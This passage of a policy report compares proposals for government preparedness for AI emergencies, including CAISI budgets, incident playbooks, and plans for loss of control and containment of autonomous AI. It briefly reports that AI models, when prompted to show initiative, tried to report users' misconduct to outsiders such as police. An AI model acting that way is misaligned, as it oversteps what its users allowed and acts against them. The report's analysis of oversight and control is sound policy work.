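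| CNAS | CAISI, with a White House working group | US and foreign models | Tests, if voluntary ones fail | 100 at CAISI | $59.2 million a year |
| Fist and colleagues | CAISI | Automated AI research | Nothing directly; it would write guidelines | 184 or more | At least $84 million a year |
| America First Policy Institute | CAISI and a State Department bureau | AI trends and foreign rivals | Nothing; company reports would be voluntary | More technical staff, hired faster | $50–100 million a year for CAISI |
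| Negele and colleagues | A temporary team under the European Commission President | AGI's effects on Europe | Nothing; it would recommend | A senior political figure and leading experts | Not given |

### An office that warns and plans

The office that Wasil and colleagues propose would forecast dangerous capabilities, stay in regular contact with developers and tell Congress where the country was unprepared. It would have no power over companies, so its influence would depend on whether the president's security advisers listened to it. It would need separate early-warning schemes, such as a hotline and regular interviews with researchers, to learn of a leap in capability.

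The office would mainly produce emergency plans. Each would contain flowcharts, the most important actions for a given situation, and contact details for AI companies, their computing suppliers and national security officials. Wasil and colleagues give the US Department of Transportation's emergency guidebook as an example. A fire crew at an overturned tanker can use it to look up the chemical inside and how far to keep people away. The office would also run drills and revise the plans afterwards.

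### Building up CAISI

CNAS wants the government to have three capacities: awareness of what new models can do, the ability to change policy quickly, and the ability to respond to incidents. CAISI would provide most of the awareness. CNAS proposes a budget for 100 staff, including ten specialists in cyber and ten in biology. It includes $34.2 million for pay and overheads, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing.

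That budget assumes salaries of $190,000. The America First Policy Institute puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000, so CAISI might struggle to fill 100 posts even with the money for them.

The most useful part of the CNAS plan for a capability leap is its distinction between incident playbooks and policy playbooks. Officials would use an incident playbook to contain damage. A policy playbook would list the legal powers available against an emerging capability and the people who must hear about it, so officials could use it before anyone was hurt. For example, it might include the "good cause" exception, which lets agencies skip the usual public comment period on a new rule. Ordinary rulemaking can take two to three years. A White House working group would keep both kinds of playbook up to date and report to Congress every quarter.

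Fist and colleagues propose that CAISI write guidelines for "the 'day after' explosive capabilities growth". The guidelines would set thresholds of unacceptable risk in automated AI research, such as an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. If a model crossed a threshold, officials would consider steering researchers and computing power away from the riskiest work and towards safety research, defences and practical uses of AI. Nobody would have to commit to the guidelines beforehand, which makes them easier to agree on but means a company could ignore them when they were most needed.

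Companies would also be more willing to hold back if they could check that rivals were doing the same. Fist and colleagues therefore propose a consortium to develop verification tools, such as meters for inferring from a data centre's power use whether it is training a model or only running one. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on this technology, so it will probably not be ready for an emergency in early 2027.

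The America First Policy Institute sets out four jobs for CAISI: lending technical experts to other agencies, connecting industry with government, analysing the frontier, and writing standards. It argues that even a small office could have foreseen AI's demand for electricity years ago by extending "straight lines on graphs". This is a good argument for a forecasting team but a weaker one for relying on that team in an emergency, because a capability leap is by definition a departure from the trend officials had planned around.

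### Plans for a loss of control

Somani and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results. They organise the response into three stages:

- *Detection*: governments and developers agree on what counts as a loss of control and which signs to look for, and governments keep track of large computing resources.
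- *Escalation*: developers write down who must be told about a warning and when, and train staff to follow the procedure.
- *Containment*: developers prepare measures that they can use quickly and adapt.

Escalation was the weakest part of preparedness in 2025. Companies' safety frameworks differed, and none gave a clear threshold for starting an emergency response. A rule that stopped tests automatically after a security alert might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

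Containment may be technically harder. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and containment may fail altogether if a model gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Spending on detection therefore also makes containment more likely to work.

Lawmakers have begun to address loss of control over AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the testing organisation Apollo Research, points to California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice, and a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would have the US Energy Department assess how likely loss of control is. None of the three measures sets out how officials would regain control.

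### A European plan

Negele and colleagues think Europe should decide its goals before it builds anything. They propose that the Commission President appoint a lead author with high political standing and technical credibility to deliver an "AGI Preparedness Report" within six months. To attract experts, the team could pay several times normal EU salaries and ignore the usual balance of nationalities. The report would give each action an owner and a timetable, and separate work that needs the EU from work that national governments must lead, such as military uses of AI.

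The proposed six-month study is modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, but a year after that report appeared, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations. Negele and colleagues argue that a wrong decision could waste hundreds of billions of euros on data centres, and that AI affects too many policy areas for separate plans to work. These arguments are persuasive for long-term investment, but Europe does not need a six-month study to compile a list of emergency contacts at each developer or to rehearse an urgent request for information under the AI Act.

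### The first hours, days and weeks

Wasil and colleagues give the clearest timetable for responding when a company's model is speeding up AI research so much that humans are losing track of it. The January 2027 research model would fit this case if the company's engineers could no longer follow its experiments. The list adds an opening step from *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal published in August 2026.

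1. *First six hours.* Investigators preserve the evidence before anyone tries to interpret it. For a research model, this would include logs of its experiments and records of the code it had changed.
2. *First 48 hours.* The government halts further development of the model, secures its weights against theft, and brings AI and national security experts together.
3. *The following weeks, and possibly years.* The president and senior advisers choose a long-term course. Wasil and colleagues speculate that the US would nationalise the development of such systems and seek a verifiable agreement with China, perhaps leading to a joint international project. If China refused, the US might run a national project and restrict China's access to chips and research.

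The 48-hour tasks vary in difficulty. The director of national intelligence, who chairs the federal AI task force, could call the meeting. The company would probably welcome help in protecting its weights. The halt would be the hardest task, because no current federal law clearly lets officials stop a company from using its own model.

The timetable also puts the halt before any thorough assessment. Officials could defend this if the halt were brief, since a short delay can be justified on much weaker evidence than a shutdown. But the plan sets no end date for the halt and does not specify which test results would let the company resume. A usable playbook would need most of its detail on the week or two in which government scientists would have to find out whether the alarm was justified, but this plan skips that period and goes from the second day to decisions about nationalisation.

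The same timetable would be of little use once a model's weights had been stolen or published. For those cases, Wasil and colleagues focus almost entirely on prevention. For example, if intelligence agencies learned that a foreign state was planning a theft, officials could lock down the data centre, approach that state diplomatically or disrupt its hackers.

### Where should the office sit?

The best argument for a new office is that somebody would be clearly responsible. CNAS describes how US aviation safety suffered when several agencies and the military shared responsibility for it, and improved after Congress created a single Federal Aviation Administration in 1958. Existing agencies also have other priorities. For example, a Commerce Department official who has to promote American AI exports may be slow to call an American model dangerous.

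However, CAISI already has testers and agreements with developers, while a new office would spend its first months finding staff. A new office can also disappear, as the White House pandemic office nearly did. CAISI is vulnerable too. The America First Policy Institute notes that no statute authorises it and wants Congress to pass one so that a later administration cannot redirect its work.

CAISI could keep the testers while a small White House team wrote the plans and declared an emergency, because the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, cannot give orders to the Pentagon or the health department. CNAS's proposed working group, led jointly by the president's science office and the National Security Council, comes close to this arrangement.

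Whether to put a preparedness office in a civilian body or an intelligence agency depends largely on secrecy. Intelligence agencies have classified knowledge, skilled hackers and information about foreign models. A civilian body can publish its methods, hire people without clearances and work more easily with foreign institutes. It may also get more cooperation from companies. CNAS reports that lawyers advised one frontier developer not to work with the government on assessing biological, chemical and nuclear dangers because of the legal and regulatory risks. Companies might be even more reluctant to work with an intelligence agency.

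Fist and colleagues propose putting the civilian CAISI at the centre, with the NSA supplying data on how well AI performs at codebreaking. This seems the better arrangement for a leap whose nature nobody yet knows, since codebreakers would have no special insight into a model that was dangerous in biology. The US government has instead given intelligence officials leading roles. The NSA director decides which models the June 2026 order covers, and an intelligence chief leads the task force.

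### Voluntary or compulsory?

Voluntary cooperation can start at once, and OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that working with CAISI and AISI helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks. The America First Policy Institute proposes extending this cooperation by letting companies send CAISI confidential reports on where AI is heading.

Candour can hurt a company. Anthropic drew criticism in 2025 for disclosing that a model, when prompted to show initiative, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to outsiders such as the police. Later tests found that several rival models sometimes did the same. A company that reports nothing can look safer than one that reports everything, and mandatory reporting would remove that advantage.

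CNAS proposes a middle course, with officials preparing a compulsory scheme now and using it if the voluntary one fails. This is sensible, but CNAS does not define failure. The July break-in could count, as could a developer's refusal to join the testing scheme. Unless officials decide beforehand what counts as failure, they will be arguing about it during the emergency.

### One plan or many?

Under a single plan for all hazards, officials learn one set of roles and use them often. China has taken this approach since the early 2000s, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that AI planners can build on it. Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar first step for the US: adding AI to the national preparedness system that already covers disasters and terrorism.

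Separate plans for AI can be more exact than general ones. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out that an industrial accident unfolds over hours or days, while an AI malfunction could spread across networks in minutes. A general plan that begins by convening a committee would be too slow for such a malfunction.

However, most of the early work, such as contacting the developer and preserving evidence, is the same in every case. A single plan could cover those steps, with a short supplement for each threat.

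### What governments have adopted

The table compares the proposals with events up to early December 2026. It does not show that any proposal caused a decision, since officials were often responding to Mythos Preview or the July break-in.

| Recommendation | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A reserve of outside experts | America First Policy Institute | In part: the June 2026 national security memorandum ordered one |
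| A group to coordinate agencies | CNAS | In part: the Super Intelligence Force, under different leaders |
| A shared definition of loss of control | Somani and colleagues | In part: voluntary US guidance defines a "control incident" |
| Talks with China on AI incidents | CNAS | In part: the US announced a dialogue and an incident channel |
| Compulsory incident reports | Fist and colleagues, for Congress | Passed over so far: the federal bills are pending |
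| CAISI as federal lead | CNAS, Fist and colleagues | Passed over in the June 2026 order |
| Government inspectors inside AI companies | Wasil and colleagues | Passed over: companies will hire their own auditors |
| A review board that can subpoena companies | CNAS | None known |
| A European AGI Preparedness Report | Negele and colleagues | None known |

Officials have mostly adopted the parts of these proposals that need no new law and place no duty on companies. The largest omission is a federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The Future Society, a non-profit that works with US officials on AI emergencies, says that no such plan exists and that "reporting is not response". The Super Intelligence Force could fill this gap with its work on rapid AI advances, which is due in February 2027.

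### Would a dedicated office do more harm than good?

One fair objection to a new office is that it would take experts away from more useful work. The America First Policy Institute counts only 20 to 30 full-time staff at CAISI and says it already has more missions than people. If an emergency office hired five of 25 testers, CAISI would lose a fifth of its capacity to an office preparing for an event that might never come. The office could avoid much of this loss by recruiting emergency managers and lawyers, who are easier to find, and borrowing testers only for drills and real alarms.

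Plans also go out of date, as the national cyber incident plan has, and AI changes quickly. CNAS notes that the length of software tasks that models could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days the White House took to produce its 2025 AI Action Plan. CNAS proposes that its working group update the playbooks continually, but assigning responsibility is not enough, since the cyber plan had a responsible agency too. Congress could set a deadline for revisions and require the agency to explain publicly if it missed one. Phone numbers and agency roles are easier to keep current than technical thresholds, and are worth having even if the thresholds are wrong.

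The most serious worry is that such an office would overreact. An office whose budget depends on emergencies has a reason to find them, and a future president could use its warnings against a company he disliked. Fist and colleagues share part of this concern and try to avoid creating any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

CNAS replies that governments overreact more when they are unprepared. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 killed nobody, but after it and the Chernobyl disaster, the US approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. This example is weaker support for CNAS than it seems, because the US already had a specialist nuclear regulator in 1979 and the backlash still happened. A better safeguard is to separate the office that raises the alarm from the official who can restrict a model, as Wasil and colleagues' design does.

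A different criticism is that a central office prepares for the wrong thing. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life because companies are adding unpredictable agents to already complex systems. On this view, countries will do best if firms, infrastructure operators and local governments can absorb these accidents and recover. A hospital with tested backups is safer whether or not the federal government has a good plan. But the hospital would still need someone in government to warn it if an unreleased model found a flaw in its software, because it could not learn this by itself.
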